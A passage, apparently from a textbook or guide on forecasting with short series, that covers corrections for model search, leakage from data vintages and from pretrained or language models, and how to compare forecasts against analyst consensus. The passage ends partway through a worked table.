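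To decide where prediction was worth using, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of models that reduced the typical revision for each spending component, and the share that reduced the revision in more than half of the 12 quarters. The second measure guards against a good average that comes from one or two quarters. For home health care, nearly half the models reduced the typical revision, but fewer than 10% reduced the revision in most quarters.

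They then applied random forests to 20 components whose combined score on the two shares was at least 0.8. This would have made revisions to total consumer spending 12% smaller on average, a reduction of about $2 billion a quarter. Among the individual models, the reduction ranged from 5.6% at the 10th percentile to 18.3% at the 90th.

The 12% gain is probably still an overestimate, because Chen and colleagues chose both the random forest and the 20 components using the same 12 quarters on which they measured it. The range from 5.6% to 18.3% does not account for this, since every model in it was tested on those same quarters. Ranking the methods across 188 industries is more reliable than ranking them on one series, but the industries all shared one economy, which had no recession in that period. A random forest cannot forecast a fall deeper than any in its training data, because it averages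 past outcomes.

Diebold (2019), who discussed the study at the conference, doubted that the nonlinearity of the machine-learning methods mattered much but thought that averaging probably did. If 20 equally accurate models have errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.9, averaging their forecasts gives a true MSE 9.5% lower than that of any single model, while picking the one with the best test score does not lower the true MSE at all. Diebold also asked about seasonal lags. The survey series were not seasonally adjusted, so some of the predictive power credited to employment data may come from seasonal patterns.

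Later work at the BEA also supports averaging models. Chen and Hood (2020) applied more conventional regressions and factor models to data as they stood at the time, from late 2009 to the end of 2019. This Chen is Baoline Chen, not the lead author of the earlier study. Revisions fell in 74% of the detailed service components, and averaging models reduced them further. The published version is Chen and Hood (2025), *Nowcasting of advance estimates of personal consumption of Services*.

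### White's reality check

A forecaster who has already run a search can correct for it afterwards. White proposed a test of whether the best model found is really better than a benchmark, such as the seasonal naive forecast. For each model and quarter, the forecaster calculates the loss differential, here the benchmark's squared error minus the model's, so that a positive number favours the model. The test then has four steps:

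1. Average each model's loss differentials over the n test quarters, multiply by √n, and record the largest result.
2. Draw n quarters at random with replacement, in runs of consecutive quarters, using the same draw for every model.
3. Recalculate each model's average for the drawn quarters, subtract its original average, multiply by √n, and record the largest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of draws in which the result of step 3 exceeds the result of step 1.

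Subtracting the original average in step 3 makes every model's expected performance equal to the benchmark's, so the draws show how good the best model would look by luck alone. Drawing runs of consecutive quarters preserves some of the correlation between neighbouring quarters. Because every model is evaluated on the same drawn quarters, the method also keeps the correlation between models, and so penalizes a search over near-duplicates less than the Bonferroni correction does.

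White illustrates the test with daily returns on the S&P 500 stock index. The candidates were 3,654 regressions, one for every set of three predictors from a list of 29 indicators that traders use, and the benchmark was a constant. Over 758 days, the best regression had a slightly lower error than the benchmark. Its p-value was 0.107 when it was treated as the only candidate and 0.367 after correction for the search, so the test gave no reason to prefer the regression to a constant.

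### Hansen's refinement

Adding many bad models to White's test can make a good one harder to detect. The test assumes that every candidate is exactly as good as the benchmark, so a poor model with erratic errors can produce the largest results in the random draws and raise the p-value.

Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability divides each model's average loss differential by its standard error, so that an erratic model no longer dominates. It also stops treating a model as level with the benchmark if the resulting t-statistic is below −√(2 ln ln n), because a model that far behind should have little influence on the p-value.

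With 758 observations the cutoff is −1.95, and few models as good as the benchmark would fall below it. With eight quarters the cutoff is −1.21, and about 13% of equally good models would fall below it by chance if their loss differentials were independent and normal. The test would therefore not fully correct for the number of models the forecaster tried. The standard errors in the denominator are also very imprecise when estimated from eight quarters.

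Extreme errors are another problem. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) adapts Hansen's test to losses with extremes so frequent that the variance is infinite. It gets its critical values by subsampling, which means recalculating the statistic on shorter stretches of the data. With eight quarters, those stretches would be only a few quarters long.

### What a correction can do with eight quarters

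White's and Hansen's tests both rely on large-sample theory. With eight loss differentials, the random draws can only reuse those eight numbers, so if none of the test quarters contained a crisis, no draw will contain one either.

Even with an ideal correction for choosing among many models, the best model needs a large advantage to pass the test. With eight independent, normal quarterly loss differentials, a single model chosen in advance needs a t-statistic of 1.9 to beat the benchmark at the 5% level in a one-sided test. The best of 20 independent models needs about 4.0, so its average advantage must be at least 1.4 times the standard deviation of the quarterly loss differential. An advantage that large is rare among sensible forecasts.

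White compares a long search to a newsletter swindle. The swindler tells half of a large group that the market will rise and the other half that it will fall, then writes again only to those who received the correct forecast. If he starts with 256 people, one of them will receive eight correct forecasts in a row. If 20 models each have an independent, even chance of beating the benchmark in any quarter, the chance that at least one of them wins all eight quarters is 7.5%, so a perfect record among the 20 would not be significant at the 5% level.

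A corrected p-value is therefore more useful for screening out weak claims than for confirming good models. If the best of 20 candidates has a p-value of 0.4, the forecaster has no good evidence that it beats the benchmark. But a real improvement of 10% or 20% would usually produce a high p-value too, so a high p-value doesn't prove that the benchmark is best.

### Precautions that use up no quarters

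Fixing the model in advance removes the need for a correction. Before calculating any test error, the forecaster writes down the predictors and lags, the training window, the benchmark, the error measure and the test quarters. For the invented company, the plan could be to use the Foster model with an expanding window and compare its RMSE with that of the seasonal naive forecast.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) describes a two-step protocol for recording such decisions and reports how graduate students in machine learning used it. It concludes that registration could reduce overfitting and reuse of the test set if researchers keep to the plan. Registration does not remove every choice that depends on the data, but it is still useful when a researcher has to depart from the plan. Its main weakness in a revenue forecast is that the researcher may remember the data. Someone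 who remembers that sales jumped in year 5 can write a plan that suits that year without running any regressions.

Logging every attempt takes a few minutes. The log should include abandoned models, changes of window and removed outliers, along with the quarterly errors of each version. If abandoned attempts are left out, White's test corrects for too small a search. The log can be compact, since White shows that a later researcher can continue an earlier one's test from the best result so far and the largest value in each random draw, provided both use the same draws, and neither has to disclose their models.

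The strongest precaution is to record each forecast before the outcome exists. *TS-Arena* (2025), a public platform for comparing pretrained forecasting models, enforces this for electricity prices, demand and generation. It gives participants the data up to the present and closes submissions before the next observation arrives. It also puts wide uncertainty ranges around the ratings of models with a short history on the platform, to warn against mistaking early success for superiority. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) follows a similar rule and is designed to include slower series as well, such as monthly economic data.

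Live testing leaves all the existing quarters available for estimation, but it takes time. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark that relies on past data, cites the wait of several months for outcomes as a drawback of live testing. The wait is longer for quarterly revenue. A series recorded every 15 minutes produces 96 outcomes a day, as many as a company's quarterly reports produce in 24 years. A forecaster who starts today will have eight live errors in two years.

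Selection can also bias the results of live forecasts. If a forecaster registers 20 models, waits two years and reports only the best, that model's test MSE will be as misleading as in a search over old data. Registering only one model, or the average of several, avoids this.

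## Keeping later information out of the test

Leakage occurs when a test uses information that was not available at the forecast origin. A forecast recorded before the outcome exists avoids this problem, but a rolling test on old data can leak even when it keeps the quarters in strict order, because the data file was compiled long after the forecast dates it covers. Leakage is obvious when cross-validation trains on later quarters, but more often it is hidden in a column of the data file or in the training of a model that the forecaster did not build.

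### One date in the release calendar

Suppose a forecaster predicts a US retailer's April to June revenue on 10 May 2022. The retailer reported its January to March revenue on 5 May. The table compares what the forecaster could have known on 10 May with the contents of a file downloaded at the end of the year. GDP growth is at an annual rate, and the first-quarter estimates and their dates come from Agyekum and Obese (2026), *Forecasting in the Fog*.

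| Predictor | Known on 10 May | In the later file |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's revenue, January–March | Yes | Yes |
| GDP growth, January–March | −1.4%, published 28 April | −1.6%, published 29 June |
| Services survey, January–March | No, complete in mid-June | Yes |
| GDP growth, April–June | No, first estimate in late July | Yes |
| Card spending, April–June | April and a few days of May | Whole quarter |

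Data files usually date a figure by the period it describes. A regression of second-quarter revenue on second-quarter GDP growth would therefore use a number that the Bureau of Economic Analysis published about 11 weeks after the forecast date. Lagging GDP by one quarter removes that error but still uses the revised figure of −1.6% instead of the −1.4% first published. Which lag is available also depends on the exact forecast date. On 10 April, neither GDP nor the retailer had a first-quarter figure, so the most recent figures for both were from the last quarter of 2021.

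To avoid these errors, the forecaster can record both the period each figure describes and the day it was released. At each forecast origin, the test then uses only the latest version of each figure released by that day. A dataset as it stood on a given date is called a vintage. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps vintages of US economic series in an archive called ALFRED.

Card spending and web traffic data often have no such archive, and a provider may recalculate its history when it adds or loses a source. The forecaster can delay these series by their usual publication lag, which corrects the timing but not the revisions. Saving a dated copy of every file each quarter takes little effort and allows later tests to use the data as they stood at the time.

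### How much revisions matter

Some series are revised far more than others after their first release. In US data since 2000, Agyekum and Obese count an average of 1.9 published values or revisions per month for the unemployment rate, 5.0 for consumer prices and 12.9 for payroll employment. Quarterly GDP averages 10.3. The changes to consumer price inflation have a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points.

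Agyekum and Obese used these vintages to test whether machine learning beats the Phillips curve, a regression that predicts inflation from current inflation and unemployment. They forecast US consumer price inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, re-estimating eight models every month and making just over 200 forecasts at each horizon. They did this twice, once with predictors as first published and once with today's revised figures. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points for five of the models.

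| Model | 3 months, first published | 3 months, revised | 12 months, first published | 12 months, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest inflation rate | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| Phillips curve | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Least squares, nine predictors | 0.97 | 0.90 | 2.17 | 1.78 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.91 | 1.80 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.30 | 1.45 |

Revised data made almost no difference to the first two models, which use only inflation and unemployment, but made the nine-predictor regression look 18% more accurate at 12 months than it would have been in practice. Gradient boosting did slightly worse with the first-published figures at three months but better at six and 12 months. Only one of the 24 differences between results from the two kinds of data was statistically significant, and Agyekum and Obese dismiss it as a numerical fault.

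So machine learning's advantage in this test did not come from hindsight, but the advantage was small. Of 12 comparisons with the Phillips curve on first-published data, only one, gradient boosting at six months, was significant at the 10% level. Twelve tests at that level would produce about one significant result by chance.

Agyekum and Obese put more weight on the finding that the random forest relied most on inflation in the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index when trained on revised data, but hardly used it when trained on first-published data. They conclude that the predictor's importance was largely due to hindsight.

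The revisions behind this conclusion look too large to be real. PCE inflation appears to change by as much as 11 percentage points after its first release, and annual GDP growth by 15. A more likely cause is a change in the base year of the index. Suppose an index stood at 110 a year ago and prices have since risen by 2%. If the statistical agency has since reset last year's level to 100, the new figure is 102, and dividing it by the old 110 gives a fall of 7%. To avoid this error, both levels in a growth rate have to come from the same vintage. A forest trained on such faulty numbers would be right to ignore them, but that would not be evidence about genuine revisions. The same error could explain much of the nine-predictor regression's poor performance.

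The forecaster must also choose which version of the outcome to forecast. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) scores its forecasts against the figures available about six months after the target month, which include early corrections but not the redefinitions made over later decades. A company's first reported revenue figure is usually close to final, though the company may restate earlier quarters after selling a division.

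### Adjustments calculated from the whole record

Leakage can also occur before any model is fitted. Suppose the invented company's forecaster removes a straight-line trend and an average seasonal pattern from all 24 quarters, then tests forecasts of what remains. Even a forecast of zero for every remainder has an RMSE of only 2.2 million over years 5 and 6. If the trend and seasonal pattern are estimated from the first four years alone, the same forecast has an RMSE of 3.0 million. The first RMSE is lower only because the forecaster used the test quarters to estimate the trend and seasonal pattern.

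Official seasonal adjustment can also bring later information into the test. Agencies estimate the seasonal pattern from quarters before and after the one being adjusted where they can, so today's adjusted figure for 2022 partly reflects data from 2023 and 2024. Using unadjusted data with a seasonal lag avoids this problem. Centred moving averages and missing values filled in from both neighbours also use later quarters.

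Standardising a predictor with its mean and standard deviation over the whole record is often harmless. Least-squares forecasts stay the same, because the coefficient and intercept change to compensate. Ridge and lasso forecasts do change, because the penalty depends on the predictor's scale, but usually not by much. Dividing revenue by its highest value in the record is riskier. The invented company's best quarter in the first four years would appear as 0.88, which implies that a later quarter is 13% higher.

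Recalculating every adjustment at each forecast origin is safest, but even careful studies make small exceptions. Carriero and colleagues, for example, transform each series according to a published list whose compilers used the full revised sample. They acknowledge that a forecaster at the start of the test would not have had this list.

### Borrowing patterns from other series

A forecaster with only 20 rows can also use data from other series. The simplest method is pooling, which estimates one set of coefficients on several similar companies. Thirty retailers with 20 rows each provide 600 rows, but because the retailers share the same quarters, these rows are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. Pooling assumes that the companies' true coefficients are similar.

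Partial pooling relaxes that assumption by averaging a company's own estimate with the group's. If the true coefficients vary between companies with variance v, and the company's own estimate has standard error s, then

best weight on the company's own estimate = v / (v + s²)

The momentum coefficient φ in the invented company's Foster model is 0.42, with a standard error of 0.22. Suppose that the true values of φ at similar companies have a precisely known average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The company's own estimate then gets a weight of 0.32, and the combined estimate is 0.34. Its typical error is 0.12, compared with 0.22 for the company's estimate alone and 0.15 for the group average.

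Pretrained forecasting models do the same on a far larger scale. Their developers estimate the parameters once, on thousands or millions of series from areas such as energy, transport and retail. A forecaster then inputs the company's 24 quarters and gets forecasts without estimating anything, which is called zero-shot forecasting. The model can reproduce patterns common to many series, such as recurring seasonal peaks or growth that fades after a jump, even when 24 quarters are too few to establish them. It cannot overfit those quarters, because it is not fitted to them, but its forecasts can still be poor if the company's series behaves unlike the training series.

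Fine-tuning a pretrained model, which means training it further on the forecaster's own data, brings overfitting back. Carriero and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Guerron-Quintana and colleagues fine-tuned Chronos-2, Amazon's 120-million-parameter pretrained model, on a short macroeconomic sample. The fine-tuned version was less accurate than the original for most combinations of variable and forecast horizon.

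### MACROCAST

MACROCAST is a small pretrained model of about one million parameters, designed so that no later information can enter a test. Carriero and colleagues first trained it on about ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, sudden breaks and other patterns. For each month of the test, they then fine-tuned a copy on series simulated from standard economic models or resampled from past observations, using only the data vintage available that month. The fine-tuning itself takes nine minutes, so repeating it for every vintage is practical.

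The test covered 123 monthly US series from August 1999 to December 2024, at horizons of up to 12 months, and excluded forecasts for the first half of 2020. The benchmark was an AR(1) regression for each series. The table gives the median ratio of each model's RMSE to the benchmark's, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| Model | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.995 |
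| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.007 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.029 |

MACROCAST beat the AR(1) for about 80% of the combinations of series and horizon, but the gains were typically small. The median improvement was 3% at one month and 0.5% at 12 months. Some series gained much more, such as payroll employment, where the RMSE was 25% lower at one month and 10% lower at 12.

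These results are encouraging for a forecaster who needs a safe default, since MACROCAST was rarely much worse than the benchmark. They are less informative for a company with only 24 quarters of data, because the model typically had up to ten years of monthly history as input and an eight-quarter test could not detect a gain of 3%.

### When the training data overlap the test

Most pretrained models lack MACROCAST's protection because their developers trained them on real data that may extend well past the forecast origins of a backtest. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tested seven pretrained models on one-quarter-ahead forecasts of annual growth in New Zealand's GDP from 1999 to 2024. Repeating the latest growth rate gave a mean absolute error of 1.44 percentage points. The three Chronos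 models had errors between 1.22 and 1.38, which were not significantly better. The base version of Salesforce's Moirai had an error of only 0.48.

An improvement of two-thirds from past growth alone is suspicious. For goods-producing industries in 2020–2022, Moirai's error was 2.7 points, compared with 11.1 for a forecast that repeated the latest growth rate. Part of that gain could be legitimate, because high annual growth is likely a year after a quarter in which output collapsed. But nothing in growth figures up to the end of 2019 indicated a lockdown. Moirai was released in 2024, so its training data could have included figures from the pandemic, though a mistake in aligning forecasts with outcomes could produce the same pattern. Moirai's advantage in forecasting national GDP shrank to 39% in the last seven quarters of the test.

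Direct leakage, in which the training data include the test series itself, is one of two kinds of test contamination that Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*. They traced 401 datasets through 22 published models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of them. Overlaps are hard to find because datasets circulate under several names and in rescaled versions.

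Indirect leakage can occur when the training data include a related series that covers the test dates, even if the test series itself is withheld. Meyer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on public transport in Madrid in which the researchers withheld metro ridership and trained a model on bus, train and road traffic data. The mean absolute error for the metro was 439 when the training data stopped at the start of the test period. It was 248, or 43% lower, when the training data also covered the test period. Pooling data from several retailers creates the same risk if the other companies' data extend past the forecast origin.

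Madrid was an extreme case, because nearly all the training series moved with the metro. Meyer and colleagues therefore tested a weaker leak by training a small model on 484 series, of which seven were stock indices, and using it to forecast the S&P 500 during the crash of early 2020. Extending the training data for the seven indices from the end of 2019 to the end of 2020 cut the forecast error up to 1 May from about 217 index points to 190. The model trained on the extended data did better in eight of ten training runs. Later in the year, when there was no common crash to learn from, the two versions were equally accurate. This is one event and one small model, but it resembles the problem in revenue forecasting, where a recession affects many companies in the same quarters.

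### What the rain gauges show

In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) looked for the effect of direct leakage in a released model, Chronos. Its training files contain daily records from one group of US rain gauges but not from other gauges in the same network. Yang and colleagues took about 300 stretches of 576 days between 2010 and 2014 from each group, and checked each value from the first group against the training files. Chronos received the first 512 days of each stretch and forecast the remaining 64.

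Gauges whose own records were used in training were slightly harder to forecast than the others, even after adjusting for how difficult the rainfall was to predict. If training on those records had helped, these gauges should have been easier. Loss was measured as cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the values that occurred. With 97.5% confidence, any hidden advantage from the training is at most 4.8% to 5.2% of the model's loss, depending on the model's size. Allowing for storms that reach several gauges at once raises this limit to between 5.2% and 5.7%. The same gauges were also harder to forecast for five models from other developers, whose published training lists do not include them, which suggests that the difference comes from the rainfall.

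Yang and colleagues then added copies of rainfall records to the training data. Exact copies produced a detectable improvement after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, but never in Moirai. The researchers estimate that Chronos's original training included each day of the gauge records about once, which would explain why they found no advantage.

The limit of about 5% is narrower than it may seem:

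- It covers one family of models and one variable, and its adjustment could have missed some other difference between the gauges.
- The study would have reliably detected only a true advantage of 11.5% or more. The limit is tighter than that because the observed difference happened to point the other way.
- It leaves out most indirect leakage. The comparison gauges recorded many of the same storms as gauges in the training data, so both groups would have benefited from it.

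The last point largely reconciles this study's results with those of Meyer and colleagues, who measured indirect leakage. Neither result transfers easily to economic data. Archives hold many copies of US GDP and the unemployment rate, so a model may train on them far more often than on the readings from one rain gauge. Google's TimesFM also improved after training on near-copies and blends of the test records, so the absence of an exact copy from the training data does not always rule out leakage.

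### Language models and past figures

Language models are another source of leakage because their training text includes reports of economic outcomes. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) showed that these models can reproduce exact economic and financial figures from before their training cutoff, the date their training data end. Telling a model to use only information from before an earlier date did not prevent this, and neither did masking, which removes identifying details from the prompt.

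If a model trained on text from 2023 gives an accurate forecast for 2021, the accuracy could come from skill or from memory, and no further test on 2021 data can fully separate the two. Lopez-Lira and colleagues add that a model may have memorized a figure even when prompts fail to elicit it, so any recall they find is a lower bound on what the model remembers.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) presents a test for whether memory affects a language model's forecasts. The model is given only a company's name, its ticker and a date, and is asked whether the share price went "up" or "down" that day, or whether the answer is "unknown". The recall score is the total probability the model gives to "up" and "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when news of a government loan sent the shares up by roughly 318%, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of about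 0.9999, although the prompt didn't mention the loan.

They then obtain ordinary forecasts from the same model, based on news headlines, and estimate

outcome = a + b × forecast + c × recall + d × (forecast × recall)

A positive d means that the forecasts are more informative where recall is stronger, which suggests that the model is relying on memory. For next-day share returns, a one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the link between forecast and outcome by about 32%. Gao and colleagues also predicted companies' capital spending two quarters ahead from earnings-call transcripts, and the corresponding figure was 12%. After the model's cutoff in December 2023, the recall score fell almost to zero and d was no longer significant.

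The regression needs many companies and dates, so it would not work on a single company with 20 rows. A forecaster can still use the recall question, which takes a minute, by asking the model whether revenue rose or fell in each test quarter. If the model answers confidently, the forecaster can discard the backtest. An answer of "unknown" is only weak evidence that the model has not seen the results.

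Forecasts made in real time suggest that the problem is serious. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT to forecast US inflation. When they prompted it to imitate forecasts from past dates, it was about as accurate as existing benchmarks, but its forecasts of inflation that was still unknown were largely inaccurate and out of date.

In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four language models web search and collected their hourly estimates of 16 US indicators before release, from December 2025 to May 2026. The best model, GPT-5, roughly matched the consensus of professional economists. When the models kept estimating for five days after a release, their estimates moved to the published figure. A backtest with unrestricted web search would therefore mainly measure whether a model can look up the answer.

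### Forecasts from after the cutoff

In a clean test, every forecast is made as of a date after the model's training cutoff. It is not enough for the outcome to become known after the cutoff. If the training data end in December 2023, a forecast of that year's fourth-quarter revenue made as of the end of September could still draw on three months of later news. To compare several pretrained models, Meyer and colleagues would start the test after the latest of the models' cutoffs.

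Testing a model only on quarters after its cutoff leaves very few forecasts to score. By early December 2026, a model with a December 2023 cutoff could have made 11 one-quarter-ahead revenue forecasts with known outcomes, from the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2026. A model with a cutoff at the end of March 2026 could have made two. Switching to a newer model therefore means restarting the count from its later cutoff. If the errors are independent and normal, the standard deviation of the measured MSE is 43% of the true value with 11 forecasts and 100% with two.

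Forecasting more often does not increase the number of outcomes available for testing. Zhao and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of estimates in six months, but a quarterly indicator produces only about two new outcomes in that time. They think no live test can fully overcome this limit. Testing 50 companies at once gives 100 errors in two quarters, but all of them depend on economic conditions in the same two quarters.

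Comparing a model's accuracy before and after its cutoff can mismeasure contamination, because the two periods may differ in other ways. In the rain-gauge study, records from after June 2024 were easier to forecast than older records from the same network. The difference was about twice that between gauges inside and outside the training data. Comparing the model with the seasonal naive forecast, which has no training data, provides a partial check. If a pretrained model's RMSE is 30% below the seasonal naive's before the cutoff and level with it afterwards, leakage is a likely explanation, though two quarters are too few to confirm it.

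Models trained separately on each vintage, as MACROCAST is, avoid the wait because every past origin can serve as a fair test. But using vintages doesn't remove the designers' knowledge of how history turned out. An economist who builds a model in 2026 and includes artificial series with sudden breaks has already lived through the pandemic, which may have influenced that choice.

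## Measuring a model against a consensus forecast

A leakage-free test measures a model's error, but whether that error is small depends on what other forecasts are available. For a listed company or a national economy, the main alternative is usually a published consensus forecast. A model that adds nothing to the consensus has little practical value, even if it beats the seasonal naive forecast by a wide margin.

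### How a consensus is built

Analysts at banks and brokerages forecast the revenue and earnings per share (EPS) of the companies they follow, and data firms collect these forecasts. Researchers mostly use data from the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System (I/B/E/S). *Experts' earning forecasts* reports that from 1987 to 2004 the consensus drew on an average of 10.7 analysts for a US company, 16.4 for a member of the S&P index and 8.7 for a Japanese company. Many companies have no consensus. Scherrmann and Elsas (2023), in *Earnings Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, report that from 1998 to 2022 fewer than half the companies in Germany's CDAX index had analysts' forecasts of annual earnings, and fewer than a fifth had quarterly ones.

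Analysts publish on different days, so a consensus mixes new forecasts with stale ones. Researchers usually keep only each analyst's latest forecast, but even that can be old. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (Ban and Mansour, 2018) accepts forecasts made up to a year before the announcement. Suppose ten analysts expect revenue of 140 million, the company warns that it has lost a customer, and six of them cut their forecasts to 130 million. The mean falls to 134 million and the median to 130 million. If revenue is 130 million, a model that uses the warning will beat the mean only because four analysts have not updated. The median also protects against a typing error in one forecast.

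Macroeconomic surveys have less trouble with stale forecasts because everyone answers at about the same time. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks a few dozen economists at banks, consultancies and universities to forecast US growth, inflation, unemployment and other series. They reply around the middle of each quarter, shortly after the first estimate of the previous quarter's GDP is published, and forecast the current quarter and the next four. The Philadelphia Fed publishes the mean, the median and the individual answers, with forecasters identified by number instead of name.

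### Why averaging is hard to beat

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts. Suppose three analysts forecast 100, 104 and 111 million and the outcome is 103 million. Their squared errors average 24.7. The forecasts have a mean of 105 million and a variance of 20.7, so the squared error of the mean is 4.0. The squared error of the mean can never exceed the analysts' average squared error.

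Averaging cannot remove errors that the analysts share. If m analysts each have an MSE of τ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, then

consensus MSE = τ² × [r + (1 − r) / m]

With ten analysts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the consensus MSE is 0.64τ², where τ² is the MSE of a typical analyst. A model as accurate as a typical analyst would therefore have an MSE 56% higher than the consensus. With 40 analysts, the consensus MSE falls only to 0.61τ².

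Analysts also know much more than a company's past revenue. Van Eijk and Ghosh (2025), in *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses*, studied revenue forecasts for 23 large technology companies over 24 quarters. The naive forecast was closer than the consensus to actual revenue in 17.0% of cases, and the seasonal naive forecast was closer in only 6.7%.

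A model is more likely to beat the consensus where analysts know less. Scherrmann and Elsas cite a 2012 study by Bradshaw and colleagues in which a random walk beat analysts' forecasts of annual EPS at longer horizons and for smaller or younger companies. Scherrmann and Elsas's own neural network, trained on about four decades of data from many companies, did at least as well as analysts, and its advantage was clearer for annual earnings than for quarterly ones.

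### A benchmark that companies try to beat

Companies beat the consensus much more than half the time, so it is too low more often than it is too high. For the second quarter of 2026, 86% of S&P 500 companies beat the EPS consensus and 77% beat the revenue consensus, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026). FactSet's five-year average for EPS is 78%, and its ten-year average is 76%. In the third quarter, the EPS figure was 84% after most companies had reported, according to MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026).

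The bias appears smaller for revenue. When about a quarter of S&P 500 companies had reported third-quarter results, 83% had beaten the EPS consensus and 66% had beaten the revenue consensus, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 EPS Beats Outnumber Revenue Beats as Earnings Upside Stays Modest* (2026).

Managers have a reason to keep expectations low. Van Eijk and Ghosh cite Skinner and Sloan's 2002 finding that missing the consensus even slightly makes the share price fall disproportionately. A company that expects revenue of 140 million can issue guidance of 137 million, wait for analysts to lower their forecasts, and then beat them. Ban and Mansour list managers' avoidance of bad surprises among the explanations researchers have proposed, along with analysts' conflicts of interest.

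The direction of the bias can depend on the forecast date. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) reports that consensus forecasts of annual EPS for US companies from 2012 to 2019 were too optimistic on average, and that the bias shrank as the announcement approached. But just before quarterly results, the consensus is usually too low. A correction estimated from consensus figures just before results could therefore make an earlier consensus less accurate.

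Analysts sometimes raise their forecasts before results. Expected growth in third-quarter earnings rose from 26.6% on 30 June 2026 to 28.5% on 4 September, according to FactSet, and most companies still beat the consensus.

The bias is regular enough that forecasters can correct for it. In January 2026, reported results and the estimates for companies yet to report implied earnings growth of 8.2% for the previous quarter. FactSet predicted double-digit growth because most companies beat their estimates.

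Ban and Mansour made the correction separately for each analyst and company by subtracting the analyst's average past error. For quarterly EPS from 2010 to 2016, this reduced the typical surprise by 15% for S&P 500 companies and 22% for NASDAQ-100 companies. They also tried giving more weight to analysts with better predicted accuracy, based on their record, experience, the age of their forecasts and three other factors. Weighting alone reduced the surprise by only 3% and 5%, while using both methods reduced it by 21% and 28%.

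These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Ban and Mansour chose companies that were in the indexes in 2016. A company that grew large enough to join an index probably beat expectations as it grew. Even so, the results are a reason to test a model against a bias-corrected consensus as well as the published one, with the correction estimated only from earlier quarters.

### The conditions of a fair comparison

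The model and the consensus must forecast the same figure. Analysts often exclude one-off items from their forecasts of earnings per share, while a model trained on published accounts includes them. Revenue forecasts may or may not include a newly acquired business, and GDP forecasts may be for the first estimate or a later revision.

*Forecasting Revenue with its Customer-Base Drivers* (2026) compares a model of sales in a consumer panel with analysts' forecasts of reported revenue for 223 companies. The paper does not present this as a direct test, because the revenue measures and the available information differ.

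The comparison must also cover the same quarters for both forecasts, without dropping any because of the result. In the consumer-panel study, the researchers removed the 25 companies with the largest differences between the analysts' errors and the model's. This keeps a few extreme cases from dominating the result, but it removes the cases where the choice of forecast mattered most.

A model's forecast must be compared with the consensus as it stood on the day the forecast was made. The consumer-panel study uses a cutoff of 31 March 2019 for both, but its analyst figure averages forecasts made over an earlier period, so it may be more out of date than the consensus available to investors on that date.

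A poor model can look good if its forecasts are made later than the consensus it is compared with. Suppose each month of a quarter brings an independent revenue surprise with a standard deviation of 2 million. A consensus from the start of the quarter has an MSE of 12, because all three surprises are still to come. Two months later, analysts who have observed the first two surprises have an MSE of 4. A poor model that uses the same two months of data has an MSE of 8. Its RMSE is 18% below that of the initial consensus but 41% above that of the consensus two months later.

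The same problem arises with macroeconomic surveys. Economists who answer the second-quarter Survey of Professional Forecasters in May do not yet have that month's employment and retail sales figures. A model run on 30 June can use them, so part of its advantage would come from several weeks of additional data.

The evidence is clearer when a model loses despite having later information. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models to forecast next-quarter EPS after reading a company's quarterly filing. The analysts' forecasts predated that filing, and the models also received a summary of them. Even so, the strongest models beat the median individual analyst in only about 40% to 43% of cases. The filings date from 2001 to 2024, so the models may also have seen some outcomes in training, which would have given them a further advantage.

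### Relative error, win rate and direction

Relative RMSE is the model's RMSE divided by the consensus RMSE over the same quarters, so a value below 1 means the model is more accurate by this measure. Relative absolute error is the same ratio calculated with the MAE or the median absolute error. The win rate is the share of quarters in which the model is closer to the outcome than the consensus is. What van Eijk and Ghosh call the hit rate is how often the model correctly predicts whether the outcome will be above or below the consensus.

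These measures can disagree. The table adds an invented consensus forecast to the invented company's last eight quarters. The growth model forecasts each quarter by adding $7.5 million to the figure for the same quarter a year earlier. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Quarter | Revenue | Consensus | Consensus error | Growth model | Model error | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
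| Year 5 Q1 | 124 | 125 | −1 | 128.5 | −4.5 | Consensus |
| Year 5 Q2 | 133 | 130 | 3 | 134.5 | −1.5 | Model |
| Year 5 Q3 | 129 | 126 | 3 | 127.5 | 1.5 | Model |
| Year 5 Q4 | 163 | 161 | 2 | 157.5 | 5.5 | Consensus |
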